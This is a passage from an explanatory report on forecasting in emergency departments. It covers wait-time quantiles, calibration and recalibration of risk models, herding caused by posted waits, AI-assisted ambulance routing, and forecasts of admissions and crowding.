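In the earlier example of a quantile forest, five similar past patients waited 20, 35, 50, 80 and 190 minutes. If underestimating the wait is as harmful as overestimating it by the same amount, the best single forecast is 50 minutes. If underestimating is three times as harmful, the best forecast is 80 minutes, and if it is nine times as harmful, 190. The forecast distribution is the same in all three cases, so a hospital that asks for "the predicted wait" without saying how it will use the number may well get the wrong one.

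Niagara Health's use of the 90th percentile, for example, makes sense if underestimating a wait is nine times as bad as overestimating it by the same amount, but rounding the forecast down removes some of that caution. Miscalibration also removes caution, but less visibly. If 30% of patients wait longer than a forecast meant to cover 90% of them, the hospital is in effect using the 70th percentile and treating an underestimate as only 2.3 times as bad as an equal overestimate.

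*Under-Promising and Over-Delivering to Improve Patient Satisfaction at Emergency Departments* (Ansari, Debo and colleagues, 2022) compared announcements of three quantiles of the predicted wait in a field experiment at an urban emergency department. Patients were most satisfied when told the 70th percentile. The 90th percentile helped less, and the median made no difference. Tuck School of Business' *How to Boost Patient Satisfaction in Emergency Departments* reports that announcing a wait raised satisfaction by 21% on average. A manager deciding whether to call in staff has to consider how a long queue affects patients' health as well as their satisfaction, and may need a higher quantile than the one shown in the waiting room.

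### What happens when the forecast is too short or too long

Suppose at 3 pm the forecast wait for the evening is 90 minutes, and the nurse in charge calls in another doctor only if the forecast is above two hours. She calls nobody, and the wait reaches three hours. By the time the screen shows this, a doctor called from home would arrive only after the worst was over.

Suppose a model predicts that a man with stomach pain will see a doctor within 90 minutes, so the triage nurse does not plan to recheck his pulse and blood pressure. He is bleeding internally, and his pulse starts to climb in the second hour. A forecast of three hours would have given her good reason to check him again halfway through. The risk is greatest if one model underestimates his wait and another underestimates his chance of deteriorating, because then neither forecast gives her a reason to check.

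Suppose the forecast is four hours and the actual wait would have been 80 minutes. A woman with chest discomfort decides to go home and see how she feels in the morning. Arora and colleagues cite research linking leaving early to return visits and poor outcomes, although patients who leave also differ in other ways from those who stay. An ambulance crew that sees the same forecast may drive another 20 minutes to a different hospital, which delays the patient's treatment and keeps the crew away from its own area for longer.

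The manager may also call in temporary staff who turn out not to be needed. In Britain, temporary staff cost about 20% more than permanent staff, according to Arora and colleagues. Missing a haemorrhage is much worse than paying for unneeded staff, so a staffing decision usually calls for a high quantile of the forecast.

Raising forecasts to avoid underestimates helps only up to a point. *Dissatisfaction-considered waiting time prediction for outpatients with interpretable machine learning* describes models trained this way at an outpatient clinic, which raised all the forecasts. The researchers worried that patients who believed a greatly exaggerated forecast would leave the waiting room and miss their turn, so they chose between models using a score that also penalises overestimates beyond a set number of minutes. The quantile formula treats each extra minute of error as equally harmful,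 so it is no longer a good guide once a long forecast makes people leave.

### Measuring calibration

Calibration-in-the-large compares the average predicted risk with the overall event rate. In the example, 7.4% of the 1,000 patients deteriorate. The average prediction is 7.4% for the calibrated model, 14.8% for the one that doubles every risk, and 3.0% for the one that divides every risk by 2.5, so this check detects both errors.

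The calibration slope measures whether the predictions are too spread out or too close together. To find it, researchers fit a logistic regression of the actual outcomes on the predictions:

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

The slope b should ideally be 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low, while a slope above 1 means they are too moderate. If researchers fix b at 1, the intercept a measures calibration-in-the-large. Its ideal value is 0, and a negative value means the predictions are too high on average.

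A model can pass one of these checks and fail the other. The two faulty models in the example have slopes of about 0.9 and 1.1, which look fine. *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* reports the opposite problem in a model that predicts which primary care patients will miss an appointment. Among 92,457 patients, the average prediction was almost exactly right, with an intercept of 0.02, but the slope was 0.41. If predictions near the average of 23% were correct, that slope means about a third of patients with a predicted risk of 50% missed their appointment, as did about 17% of those with a predicted risk of 10%.

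The calibration curve shows more than either number. It plots the observed event rate against the predicted risk, and a well-calibrated model's curve stays close to the diagonal. A reader can use it to check whether the predictions are accurate at the threshold. For an accurate curve, *Calibration* cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without. That means about 2,700 patients at the example's event rate of 7.4%, and 20,000 if the outcome affects one patient in 100.

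### Groups that the average hides

All these measures can look good while a model is wrong about particular kinds of patient. Suppose that, of the 300 patients with an average risk of 8%, the 150 who speak the hospital's language have a risk of 4% and the 150 who need an interpreter have a risk of 12%. A model that gives them all 8% is perfectly calibrated overall. But at a threshold of 10%, staff monitor none of them, and 18 patients who need an interpreter deteriorate unobserved. Monitoring all 150 patients who need an interpreter would have raised net benefit from 0.022 to about 0.026.

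*Same Hospital, Different Outcome* gives an example of this from a study of stroke patients in northern Israel. A model of death in hospital predicted 25.4 deaths among Jewish patients, and 31 died. It predicted 15.6 among Arab patients, and 10 died. The errors cancel out, so the predicted total matches the actual total of 41, as expected when a regression is tested on the same 487 patients it was fitted to. The numbers are small, and the gap in either group alone could be chance. The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048).

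Researchers usually check calibration in groups chosen in advance, such as men and women. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead used a random forest to sort patients into "pockets" whose characteristics predict the outcome in similar ways, then measured the average error in each pocket on separate data. They applied this method to APACHE IVa, a score that intensive care units use to predict deaths, which earlier work had shown to predict too many. In this exploratory analysis, much of the excess was in a low-risk pocket containing half of the stays, where predicted mortality was more than twice the actual rate. They found no such error in a moderate-risk pocket.

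The method also separates two explanations for a gap between groups. Black patients, for example, may more often have the kind of illness that a model underestimates in everyone, or the model may underestimate risk in Black patients compared with otherwise similar white patients. Better predictors of the illness might fix the first problem but not necessarily the second. Modenesi and colleagues test a pocket only if it has at least 100 patients and at least ten expected events, and they list the rest as untested. Many emergency departments would have a long list because they have little data on their smallest groups of patients.

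### How seldom emergency studies report calibration

*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of triage technology but could not combine their calibration results, because the studies reported them too inconsistently. It judged only one of the 14 studies of prediction models to have a low risk of bias. The main weaknesses were in the statistical analysis.

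Even studies that report calibration may have tested it weakly. In *Machine learning-based mortality prediction models for emergency department patients*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared nine models at a Chinese hospital and described the calibration of the best one as excellent, based partly on its Brier score of 0.060. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a death, 0 for survival), so lower is better. But it rewards ranking patients well by risk as well as calibration, so a low score does not show that the probabilities are right.

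Of the study's 278 test patients, 32 died. Giving every patient the same 11.5% risk would have produced a Brier score of 0.102. The study's logistic regression scored 0.101, although its AUROC was 0.95. It ranked patients extremely well, but by the Brier score its probabilities were practically no better than giving everyone the average risk.

Jiang and colleagues also plotted calibration curves and compared death rates in four bands of predicted risk. The best model put 235 of the 278 patients below 25%, 34 above 75%, and nine in between. The death rate in the lowest band was 2.1%. However, a hospital with a 10% threshold would need to know whether death rates differ as predicted between patients at 5% and 15%, and both groups fall in the same band. The test set also included only 32 deaths, far below the suggested 200.

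### Recalibrating on local data

A hospital can repair calibration by running the model on its own recent patients, comparing the predictions with what happened, and adjusting them. The simplest adjustment changes only the intercept, which moves all the risks up or down together. The hospital can also adjust the slope, or refit the whole model if it has enough patients. Hoessly points out that recalibration is much easier than improving discrimination, which usually takes better predictors or a new model. In the example, halving the doubled risks brings net benefit back to 0.022.

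Recalibration can work very well. Van Calster and Vickers tested a model on 315 patients in Indiana that had been built on 150 Norwegian patients with testicular cancer. It predicted whether the tissue left after chemotherapy was benign. Its calibration slope was 0.53, and at some thresholds using it was worse than treating everybody or nobody. After recalibration it was no longer worse at any threshold, but they recalibrated and tested it on the same patients, which makes the result look better than it should.

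But changing the intercept cannot correct the shape of the curve. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts coronary aneurysms in children with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels. Because the researchers had trained it on data with extra copies of the rare cases, a common technique, it predicted more than 18 times as many aneurysms as occurred. A new intercept corrected the total, but the highest predicted risks were still too high, and above a threshold of 28% using the model was no better than treating nobody.

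More flexible methods have limits too. *Reply to 'Interpreting the clinical utility and generalizability'*, written by the developers of a model for surgical patients, reports that the model's average predictions were close to correct at other hospitals after recalibration. The calibration slopes were close to the ideal of 1 for death but as low as 0.48 for two other complications.

A hospital also can't tell from its event rate how to correct a model's predictions. *Calibration* describes a model of coronary artery disease from 18 centres where 31% of patients had the disease. In Innsbruck the model's predictions were too high and too extreme, although the higher disease rate there, 44%, would suggest they'd be too low. Only a check against local outcomes could have revealed this, and a small hospital may take years to collect enough outcomes, by which time its patients and treatments may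 have changed.

Recalibrating all the predictions together does not correct errors that cancel out between groups of patients. In the example with interpreters, the model gives both groups 8%, and no new intercept or slope can separate them. The hospital would have to add the missing information to the model or recalibrate each group separately, which requires data from many more patients.

Recalibration also cannot help if the model predicts the wrong thing. Modenesi and colleagues discuss an American algorithm that selected patients for extra care based on predicted medical costs. Its cost predictions were about equally well calibrated for Black and white patients. But less money was spent on Black patients than on white patients who were just as ill, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs, and recalibrating it on local costs would have preserved the error. A model that predicts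 admission has a similar weakness if doctors admit fewer patients when the wards are full, because recalibration would fit its predictions to the number of free beds as well as to how ill the patients are.

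## Showing predicted waits to patients and ambulance crews

A wait posted on a website reaches thousands of people at once, whereas a nurse's mistake in acting on a wrong forecast usually affects a few patients. Because the choices of people who see the posted wait change the queue, posting can make waits shorter or longer, depending mainly on how many people respond and how old the posted figure is.

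### The case for posting waits

By 2010, American hospitals were advertising their emergency department waits on billboards and by text message. Medical Xpress (2010) reported that these hospitals tended to have several emergency departments in one region, usually in the suburbs. Akron General, for example, had four centres about half an hour apart. Someone who needed stitches might drive a bit further for a shorter wait, so a hospital chain could spread patients across its departments without losing them to a competitor.

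In a hypothetical example, two departments, North and South, are equally far from everyone. Each calls eight patients an hour in from its waiting room, and 16 new patients set out every hour. At noon six people are waiting at North and two at South, so the waits are 45 and 15 minutes. If a quarter of the new patients look up the waits and go to South, and the rest split evenly, South gets ten patients in the next hour and North gets six. By 1 pm four people are waiting at each, and both waits are 30 minutes.

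The average of the two waits is the same as before, but nobody has to wait 45 minutes. The average also falls if informed patients keep one department from running out of people to treat while a queue builds at another. Arora and colleagues suggest giving patients a personal range of waits for each nearby hospital and the travel time to it, and use an example to show that this could spread the load more evenly.

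### When everyone acts on the same number

Now suppose that all the new patients look up the waits, and that the display changes only once an hour.

| Time | Waits if a quarter respond (North / South) | Waits if everyone responds (North / South) |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | 45 / 15 minutes | 45 / 15 minutes |
| 1 pm | 30 / 30 minutes | 0 / 75 minutes |
| 2 pm | 30 / 30 minutes | 60 / 15 minutes |
| 3 pm | 30 / 30 minutes | 0 / 75 minutes |

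At noon everyone heads for South. By 1 pm ten people are waiting there, while staff at North have had nobody to call in for 15 minutes. When the display updates, everyone goes to North, and an hour later they all go back to South. A patient who picks South because the 2 pm display shows a 15-minute wait, and arrives just before 3 pm, will wait about 75 minutes, although North is empty by then. This is called herding, in which many people make the same choice because they have the same information, and their combined choices make that information wrong.

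Posted waits can be out of date because recent waits lag behind the queue, the display may refresh only occasionally, and people need time to travel. *Managing Information in Queues* (Pender, Rand and Wesson, 2016) gives the example of JFK Medical Center in Florida, whose website at 4:04 pm showed a 12-minute wait as of 3:44. By the time someone half an hour away arrived, that number would be 50 minutes old.

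Pender and colleagues worked out how old the information can be before the queues start to swing. In their model, patients choose between two departments according to how many people were at each one some time ago. The share who choose the first is

e^(−q₁) / (e^(−q₁) + e^(−q₂))

where q₁ and q₂ are those earlier numbers. Let v be the difference between the two departments' numbers, λ the total rate of arrivals, μ the rate at which each patient leaves (one divided by the average stay), and Δ the age of the information. When the departments are nearly balanced,

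rate of change of v = −(λ/2) × v(t − Δ) − μ × v(t)

The last term shrinks the difference, because more patients leave the fuller department. The term with λ is the correction that new arrivals make, and it depends on the difference as it was Δ ago. If Δ is long, people keep going to the department that used to be emptier even after it has become the fuller one. The critical delay is

Δcr = 2 × arccos(−2μ/λ) / √(λ² − 4μ²)

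The two departments settle into balance if the delay is below the critical value, and swing back and forth indefinitely if it is above. If ten patients arrive during an average stay, the critical delay is 0.36 of a stay, or about 65 minutes when the average stay is three hours. If 40 arrive, it is only about 15 minutes, so a display that is 20 minutes old would start the swings. Pender and colleagues also proved that displaying a moving average of past queue lengths can cause these swings.

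The model greatly overstates how strongly people react. In it, every patient responds to the information, distance doesn't matter, and 88% of patients choose a department with just two fewer people in it. The formula is therefore unsuitable for setting a hospital's refresh rate, but it explains why busy systems need fresher information.

### A simulation of three Hong Kong departments

Zou and colleagues studied herding under more realistic conditions, using records of 317,519 visits in 2019 to the three public emergency departments on Hong Kong Island. Their simulated patients come from 38 districts, at hourly rates based on the records. About 32% arrive by ambulance, and the posted waits don't affect which hospital they are taken to. Walk-in patients who use the display go to the hospital with the lowest total of travel time and posted wait, and other walk-in patients go to the one they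 can reach fastest. The researchers varied the share of walk-in patients who use the display, called the adoption rate, from 0 to 100%.

The researchers compared seven forecasting methods. One was a perfect forecast, which is possible only in a simulation. Four used recent waits: the rolling average, exponential smoothing, the last patient's wait and the 95th percentile. The other two were linear regression and a neural network. The display updated continuously or every 5, 15 or 30 minutes. The researchers simulated each combination of method and update interval for 5,050 weeks and discarded the first 50. When nobody used the display, the mean simulated wait was 78.2 minutes, close to the 78.8 minutes in the real records.

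With perfect forecasts and full adoption, the mean wait fell by 29%, to 55.6 minutes. The standard deviation fell by 42%, and the share of patients who left without being seen fell from 2.83% to 1.73%. The most crowded department had the largest reduction in mean wait, at 39%. The least crowded still had an 18% reduction, presumably because it also has crowded hours and can then send patients elsewhere.

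Displaying the 95th percentile of recent waits, as Hong Kong's public hospitals do, shortened the mean wait only when few people followed the display. The mean wait fell by 9% at 10% adoption, but the effect turned from benefit to harm at about 20%. At full adoption the mean wait was about 153 minutes, 96% longer than with no display. The other three methods that use recent waits also helped at low adoption and did harm at high adoption.

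Out-of-date information is one reason, but probably not the only one. The simulated patients treat the 95th percentile as their own likely wait. If two hospitals post waits of four and two hours, but their typical waits are 90 and 45 minutes, a patient who believes the display will accept almost two extra hours of travel to save 45 minutes.

Regression and the neural network, which can take the current queue into account, kept the mean wait within 4% of the perfect forecast's result at every adoption rate. Updating every five minutes was practically as good as updating continuously. With updates every 30 minutes, waits under the neural network rose slightly at high adoption rates. Frequent updates did not make up for poor forecasting methods, since the 96% increase happened with continuous updates.

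As adoption rose, the errors of the four simple methods shrank at first, while patients were evening out the queues, and then grew again when herding set in. A hospital that tests a forecast before showing it to anyone may therefore misjudge how accurate it will be once people use it.

The simulation probably exaggerates both the benefits and the harms. In its main version, people who use the display will switch hospitals to save a single minute, and they have no preference for a hospital they know or trust. In other versions, patients switch only if they would save at least 15 or 30 minutes. Regression would probably also fall further short of a perfect forecast in real departments, which, unlike the simulated ones, do not treat patients in order of arrival.

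### How patients respond in practice

Few patients in Hong Kong seem to use the posted waits. *Patient Sensitivity to Emergency Department Waiting Time Announcements* (Park, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.3 million visits to 17 emergency departments and estimated that 3.1% of patients take the posted wait into account. Those patients are willing to travel another 4.8 km to wait an hour less.

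The researchers inferred this from where people went and did not ask whether they had seen the display. An earlier draft by Park and colleagues, with slightly different estimates, explains the method. For each visit, they compared the five hospitals nearest the patient's home district by distance and by the wait posted about half an hour before the patient registered. They modelled patients as two groups, one that responds to posted waits and one that does not, and found the split that best explains the visits. For responsive patients at triage level 4 of 5 (semi-urgent), a hospital's score in the model falls by 1.81 for each hour of posted wait and by 0.40 for each kilometre of distance, which implies they would travel about 4.5 km farther to save an hour.

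The second-nearest hospital was on average 5.1 km further away than the nearest, so a typical responsive patient would switch only if it saved about an hour. This may explain why the benefits are much smaller in Park and colleagues' own simulation of the three Hong Kong Island departments. They estimated that raising the share of responsive patients to 15%, and basing the posted wait on the last hour instead of the last three, would shorten the mean wait by 4.6% and reduce the number of patients who leave without being seen by 8.5%.

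In the draft's simulation with the three-hour window, increasing the share of responsive patients began to do harm once that share reached roughly 20% to 30%, close to Zou and colleagues' turning point. The agreement is not independent confirmation, because Huiyin Ouyang worked on both studies and both simulate the same three departments.

Zou and colleagues put real adoption below 3%. Their results suggest that at this level, displaying even the 95th percentile of waits does no harm in Hong Kong and probably helps a little, although the researchers warn that simple forecasts may already be making hospitals less efficient. The danger would come if many more people started using the display, for example because a popular map app added posted waits to its directions.

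In *The Impact of Delay Announcements on Hospital Network Coordination and Waiting Times*, Dong, Yom-Tov and Yom-Tov (2019) found evidence that American patients also respond to posted waits when choosing a hospital, and that this can improve coordination between hospitals and shorten waits. Their analysis covered more than 200 hospitals that post waits (Kurczy, 2019, *Improving Hospital Operations, Bed by Bed*). Park and colleagues call the effect synchronisation, meaning that waits at neighbouring hospitals move together, as they should if patients leave the longer queue for the shorter. A flu outbreak can also make waits rise together, so synchronisation alone does not prove that patients are responding to posted waits.

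In numerical experiments based on real data, Dong and colleagues found that posting historical average waits can make queues swing between hospitals and lengthen waits. Pender and colleagues cite Dong's work as empirical evidence that such swings occur in American hospitals. Dong told Kurczy that hospitals should replace the usual four-hour average with more up-to-date information.

Strobel (2024) provides the best evidence that the display itself changes behaviour, using the rounding of forecasts at Niagara Health in Ontario. Forecasts of 89 and 91 minutes describe almost the same queue, but patients may see 60 minutes in one case and 90 in the other. Within three hours, an extra 30 displayed minutes reduced the number of people waiting by 15% at urgent care centres and by 2% at emergency departments. The comparison is imperfect because unusually many forecasts fall just above the half-hour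 marks, but the smaller effect at emergency departments is consistent with the low response in Hong Kong.

Xie and Youash give weaker evidence from two hospitals in Ontario, 8.5 km apart, which began posting average waits online in 2009. In their tables, the change in patients' choices is not statistically significant, and the 95th percentile of waits rose from 270 to 287 minutes at one hospital and from 260 to 266 at the other. Yet they report in their abstract that patients moved towards the shorter queue and that the 95th percentile fell. The share of long waits fell from about 13% to under 10%, although they define long waits as over four hours in the text and over two in the table. The website gave only a daily average, which would have told patients little about the queue when they set out.

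### Patients who leave, delay or travel further

None of these field studies measured whether posted waits change the share of patients who leave without being seen. Zou and colleagues and Park and colleagues both report reductions, but these come from simulations in which people leave because they have waited too long, so shorter queues automatically reduce the number who leave.

Displaying a predicted wait may keep some patients in the waiting room who would otherwise leave because they imagine a longer wait than they face. A long forecast could instead prompt patients to leave. Park and colleagues cite call-centre research in which customers who heard a long forecast hung up more often and sooner, while those who heard a short one were more patient. A fall in the recorded share of patients who leave before being seen could also be misleading, because someone who sees a five-hour wait and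 stays at home never registers. A hospital could therefore report fewer patients leaving while more people go without care.

Doctors have worried for years that seriously ill people might act on posted waits. In *Advertising Emergency Department Wait Times*, Weiner describes the concern that a patient might misjudge an emergency and travel to a more distant hospital. He discusses three sample cases and advises caution because there was little rigorous evidence. In *Online Publication of Emergency Department Wait Times*, Matthew Walker reviewed 11 articles and concluded that the safety concerns were theoretical and "likely overstated". But only one of the 11 tested whether posting waits shortened them, so the review had little evidence about how posted waits affect patients.

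Strobel found that the patients who stayed away mostly had milder conditions, but that sicker patients stayed away too when predicted waits were very high. These sicker patients may have gone to another hospital or a family doctor, or gone without care. The finding is the clearest evidence that a posted wait can deter people who need emergency treatment, and it suggests that the risk is greatest when departments are most crowded.

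In a draft paper, Park and colleagues estimated that 0.8% of urgent patients (triage level 3) in Hong Kong respond to posted waits, compared with 4.8% of non-urgent patients (level 5). The few urgent patients who responded seemed willing to travel 12.3 km to save an hour, about three times as far as less urgent patients. The 12.3 km estimate is fragile, because it fell to 1.9 km when the researchers analysed all three triage levels together.

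If some urgent patients do travel that far, they may lose more time than they save. For level 3 patients, the wait posted at the nearest hospital averaged 2.9 hours, but their actual wait averaged 26 minutes. The posted wait is longer because it is a 95th percentile that includes less urgent patients. Someone with a serious condition could therefore spend an extra half hour travelling to avoid a three-hour wait they would not have had.

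Patients with mild conditions can instead be misled into expecting too short a wait. Healthcare Dive describes an Orlando television station's investigation of several Florida hospitals. Many advertised waits of around 30 minutes, but when reporters phoned, staff told them to expect three to four hours. One hospital explained that its website showed the average wait for all patients over the previous 60 minutes. That average includes urgent patients, who are seen sooner, so it can be far shorter than the wait for someone with a sprained ankle.

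Park and colleagues suggest posting separate waits for urgent and less urgent patients. The health authority in Perth already posts the average wait for level 4 patients and the number of people waiting. Separate waits would be more relevant, but patients would still have to judge their own urgency before seeing a nurse. None of these studies checked whether people who delayed care or travelled further because of a posted wait came to harm, so the size of the risk is unknown.

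### Directing ambulances

Ambulance crews should be easier to spread between hospitals than patients who choose a hospital themselves. A dispatcher can assign patients one at a time and count each against the receiving hospital's capacity before assigning the next, which prevents most herding. Park and colleagues cite a simulation by Fatma and Ramamohan in which a central system used predicted delays to divert patients and reduced congestion, but worked less well as the predictions became less accurate.

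Columbia Business School describes a proposal to divert patients at the start of a predicted surge, because those who arrive early in a surge delay everyone who comes after them. A hospital that starts diverting patients only once it is crowded can't prevent the long waits. But if the predicted surge doesn't come, the diverted patients travel further for no benefit.

*A Novel Artificial Intelligence–Enhanced Digital Network for Prehospital Emergency Support* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of CONNECT-AI, an ambulance routing system, in northwest Seoul and the neighbouring city of Goyang. The system used data from microphones, cameras and monitors in the ambulance to predict what treatment the patient would need. It combined this prediction with live data on crowding, beds and emergency procedures at nine emergency departments and gave the crew a ranked list of hospitals.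 Crews could also ask several hospitals at once to accept a patient, instead of phoning them one after another. Because the system used hospitals' current capacity, the study did not test routing by forecast waits or crowding.

In this non-randomised study in 2021, one region used the system for 16 weeks and then returned to normal practice for 16 weeks, while the other did the reverse. This design helps to separate the system's effect from seasonal changes, but only if crews use the system for most patients. Crews often didn't use it, partly because they had to wear a microphone and operate an extra screen. The analysis included 2,226 patients transported with the system and 12,627 without it. The two groups differed because crews tended to use the system for patients with fever or breathing problems, whom hospitals were often reluctant to accept during the pandemic.

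The system did not shorten journeys overall. The median transport time was 10 minutes with it and 9 minutes without it, a small but statistically significant increase. The share of unusually long journeys, the main outcome, rose from 27.5% to 29.7%. Goyang had fewer long journeys with the system, but northwest Seoul had more. Typical journeys took around ten minutes, so there was little time to save. But among patients with fever or breathing problems, who were harder to place, the share of long journeys fell from 36.5% to 30.1%.

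Of the patients transported with the system, 1.1% died in the emergency department, compared with 1.5% of the others, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). The difference was statistically significant only for patients taken to the hospital the system recommended, 0.64% of whom died. That comparison is even less reliable, because crews may have ignored the recommendation when a patient was too ill to go anywhere but the nearest hospital.

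The patients transported with the system were also less likely to be unresponsive when the crew assessed them (1.4% against 2.5%). At the control group's rate, the system group would have had about 23 more unresponsive patients. It had about nine fewer deaths than it would have had at the control group's death rate, and that difference would disappear if roughly two in five of those extra patients had died. Other differences suggest that the system group was sicker, since more of its patients needed admission. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, take the study as a sign that AI improved the choice of hospital, but the groups were too different for the comparison to show that it saved lives.

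## Forecasting crowding and admissions so that staff can act early

Besides using posted waits and ambulance routing to influence where patients go, hospitals use forecasts to prepare for those who come anyway. They can find ward beds before doctors ask for them or call in staff before the waiting room fills. Many studies have found such forecasts fairly accurate, but few have tested whether acting on them shortens patients' time in the department. Two hospitals that tested this found that visits of four or five hours became 11 or 12 minutes shorter.

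### From individual chances to a number of beds

A bed planner needs to know how many beds to find and how far off that number might be. Suppose five patients are in the department, and a model gives them a 90%, 60%, 30%, 20% and 10% chance of admission. These chances add up to 2.1, so the group will need about two beds on average.

To work out the spread, the computer adds one patient at a time. For the first two, the chance that neither needs a bed is 0.1 × 0.4, or 4%. The chance that both do is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%, which leaves 42% for exactly one. With the third patient, there are two ways to need exactly two beds. Either the first two patients both need one and the third doesn't (0.54 × 0.7), or one of the first two needs a bed and so does the third (0.42 × 0.3). Together these make 50%. After the same step for the fourth and fifth patients, the forecast is:

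| Beds needed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 2% | 23% | 44% | 25% | 5% | 0.3% |

A planner who holds two beds has a 31% chance of being short, and one who holds three has a chance of about 5.5%. The calculation assumes that the five outcomes are independent. If the doctor on duty admits patients unusually readily, all five chances are too low at once, and the number of admissions varies more than the table shows.

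The London teaching hospital that emails forecasts to its bed planners adds two more steps. The planners want forecasts for the next four or eight hours, but some patients will go to a ward later than that. Suppose that, among past patients who went to a ward, 80% were still in the emergency department after two hours and 32% after six. If a patient has been there for two hours and will need a ward bed, the chance of moving within the next four hours is (80 − 32)/80 = 60%. If the patient's chance of admission is also 60%, the chance of needing a bed in that window is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%.

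For patients who have not arrived yet, the system uses a Poisson distribution, the standard model for how many independent events happen in a fixed period. Suppose all five patients in the example leave within the window, and on average one more patient arrives and needs a bed. The expected number of beds needed rises from 2.1 to 3.1, and the chance of needing more than three rises from 5.5% to 35%. A planner who counted only the patients already in the building would badly underestimate the risk of running out of beds.

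The London system has 12 models for patients at different points in the visit, from arrival to 12 hours. Age, previous admissions and arrival by ambulance matter most at first, and blood results and calls to specialists matter more later. Discrimination is best between 90 minutes and three hours after arrival, with an AUROC of 0.90. By then staff may already have asked a specialist to see the patient, and that request is one of the model's strongest inputs. The most accurate forecasts therefore partly reflect a decision that staff have begun to make, and they give less warning than earlier forecasts.

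The developers tested the 4 pm forecast of admissions over the next eight hours on 97 days in the winter of 2019–20. It missed by 4.0 admissions on average, compared with 6.5 for a rolling average of the past six weeks. On data from the pandemic, the average errors were 4.2 and 4.9. The forecast lost most of its advantage even though the developers had adjusted the system to use only recent data on how long admissions take. They did not test whether patients boarded for less time or the hospital cancelled fewer operations.

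### A comparison with triage nurses

Triage nurses can also predict which patients will be admitted. In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025) asked nurses at six Mount Sinai hospitals in New York to record, at the end of triage, whether they expected each adult to be admitted. Over two months, 574 nurses recorded predictions for 46,912 visits. The researchers compared these with the predictions of a model that used the patient's age, vital signs, history and triage notes.

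| | Nurses | Model (30% threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that were right | 81.6% | 85.4% |
| Admissions correctly predicted | 64.8% | 70.8% |
| Predicted admissions that happened | 52.2% | 60.6% |

The model did better than the nurses on all three measures, and adding the nurses' answers did not improve it. The share of admissions correctly predicted is more informative than overall accuracy. Judging from the nurses' results, only about 20% of these patients needed admission, so predicting that everyone would go home would have been right about 80% of the time. The model correctly predicted six percentage points more of the admissions than the nurses did, which comes to about 550 more in two months, or one or two a day at each hospital.

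The comparison may also have been a little unfair to the nurses because they could not record how sure they were. Nover and colleagues cite earlier work in which nurses outperformed an objective scoring tool when they were confident that a patient would need admission.

The title of Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care* goes beyond what the study tested. The study compared two sets of predictions but did not test whether either made care more timely. About four in ten patients whom the model predicted would be admitted went home instead. Nover and colleagues warn that a hospital might hold beds for such patients while others who already need a ward bed wait in the emergency department.

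### Forecasting a crowded afternoon

To warn of crowding, researchers must define it, and their definitions vary widely. In *Early Warning Software for Emergency Department Crowding*, Tuominen, Koivistoinen and colleagues (2023) ran a forecasting program on live data at Tampere University Hospital in Finland from January to May 2022. The department has 65 beds and 41 seats. They counted it as crowded when it held at least 88 patients, a level it reached on the busiest quarter of days.

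Every hour, the program forecast the number of patients for each of the next 24 hours. Its only input was past numbers of patients. It used Holt-Winters methods, which extend exponential smoothing to data with a trend and a daily rhythm. In the simplest version,

forecast for h hours ahead = current level + h × trend + usual deviation at that hour of the day

and the program updates all three parts as new counts come in.

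The AUROC was 0.94 for crowding one hour ahead and 0.79 for crowding 24 hours ahead. Every crowded hour in the data came after 2 pm, so a rule that flagged every hour from 2 pm to midnight, without any information about patients, would have scored about 0.8, roughly the same as the 24-hour forecast.

Tuominen and colleagues also ran a more useful test of whether the program could predict if the department would become crowded within the next 24 hours. At midnight its AUROC was about 0.5, no better than chance. The AUROC of the best version at each time rose to 0.72 at 11 am, 0.84 at 1 pm and 0.90 at 3 pm. Crowding was most common around 6 pm, so the program gave a fairly reliable warning a few hours before the peak, but not the night before, when a manager could still have changed the next day's rota.

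The version with the smallest average error, about ten patients, was a worse alarm than another version. Its forecasts for more than four hours ahead stayed below the alarm threshold in most of the crowded periods.

The program also failed to produce about 15% of its forecasts, mainly because a problem with login credentials stopped it for two weeks in February and three days in April. This harmed nobody because staff were not acting on the forecasts, which were only stored for later scoring. A hospital that relied on such a program would need a plan for outages.

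The same group then changed the target in *Forecasting Mortality Associated Emergency Department Crowding with LightGBM and Time Series Data* (Nevanlinna, Eidstø and colleagues, 2025). They called a day crowded if occupancy was above 90% for at least three hours, a level they had earlier linked to more deaths within ten days. This is a better target than the busiest quarter of days, which is the same share of days however well or badly the department copes. The inputs were the previous week's hourly occupancy, the calendar, the weather and the number of free hospital beds in the region. The researchers tested the model on past data from January 2019 to February 2020, retraining it each day on all earlier data.

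At 8 am, before crowding had begun, the AUROC was 0.78. The published error rates imply that about 21 of every 100 test days were crowded. The 8 am alarm would have caught 12 of them, missed 9, and gone off on 15 days that were not crowded. By 11 am the AUROC had risen to 0.82, but the alarm caught only half of the crowded days. The number of warnings also depends on the threshold, so it did not rise with the AUROC.

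*Crowding in real-time* describes the Dutch CRAMMED study, in which Schippers, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a hospital in Dordrecht would be diverting ambulances, or about to do so, within the next hour. Their neural network had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.73 for a modified version of NEDOCS, a widely used crowding score calculated from patient numbers, beds and the longest waits. Some of this success came from recognising crowding that had already begun, because an hour counted as crowded if a diversion was already under way.

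The alarm threshold is a bigger problem. To catch 85% of the crowded periods, the researchers had to set it at a predicted risk of 5.3%. In 100 hours, the alarm would have been on for about 58 and correct for ten of them. By the threshold formula, this is worthwhile only if missing a crowded hour is as harmful as about 18 needless alarms. That may be true if the alarm prompts the nurse in charge to look at the board, but it is unlikely to be true if the alarm calls a doctor in from home. An hour is also little time to bring anyone in, and half of the full diversions in the data lasted 59 minutes or less.

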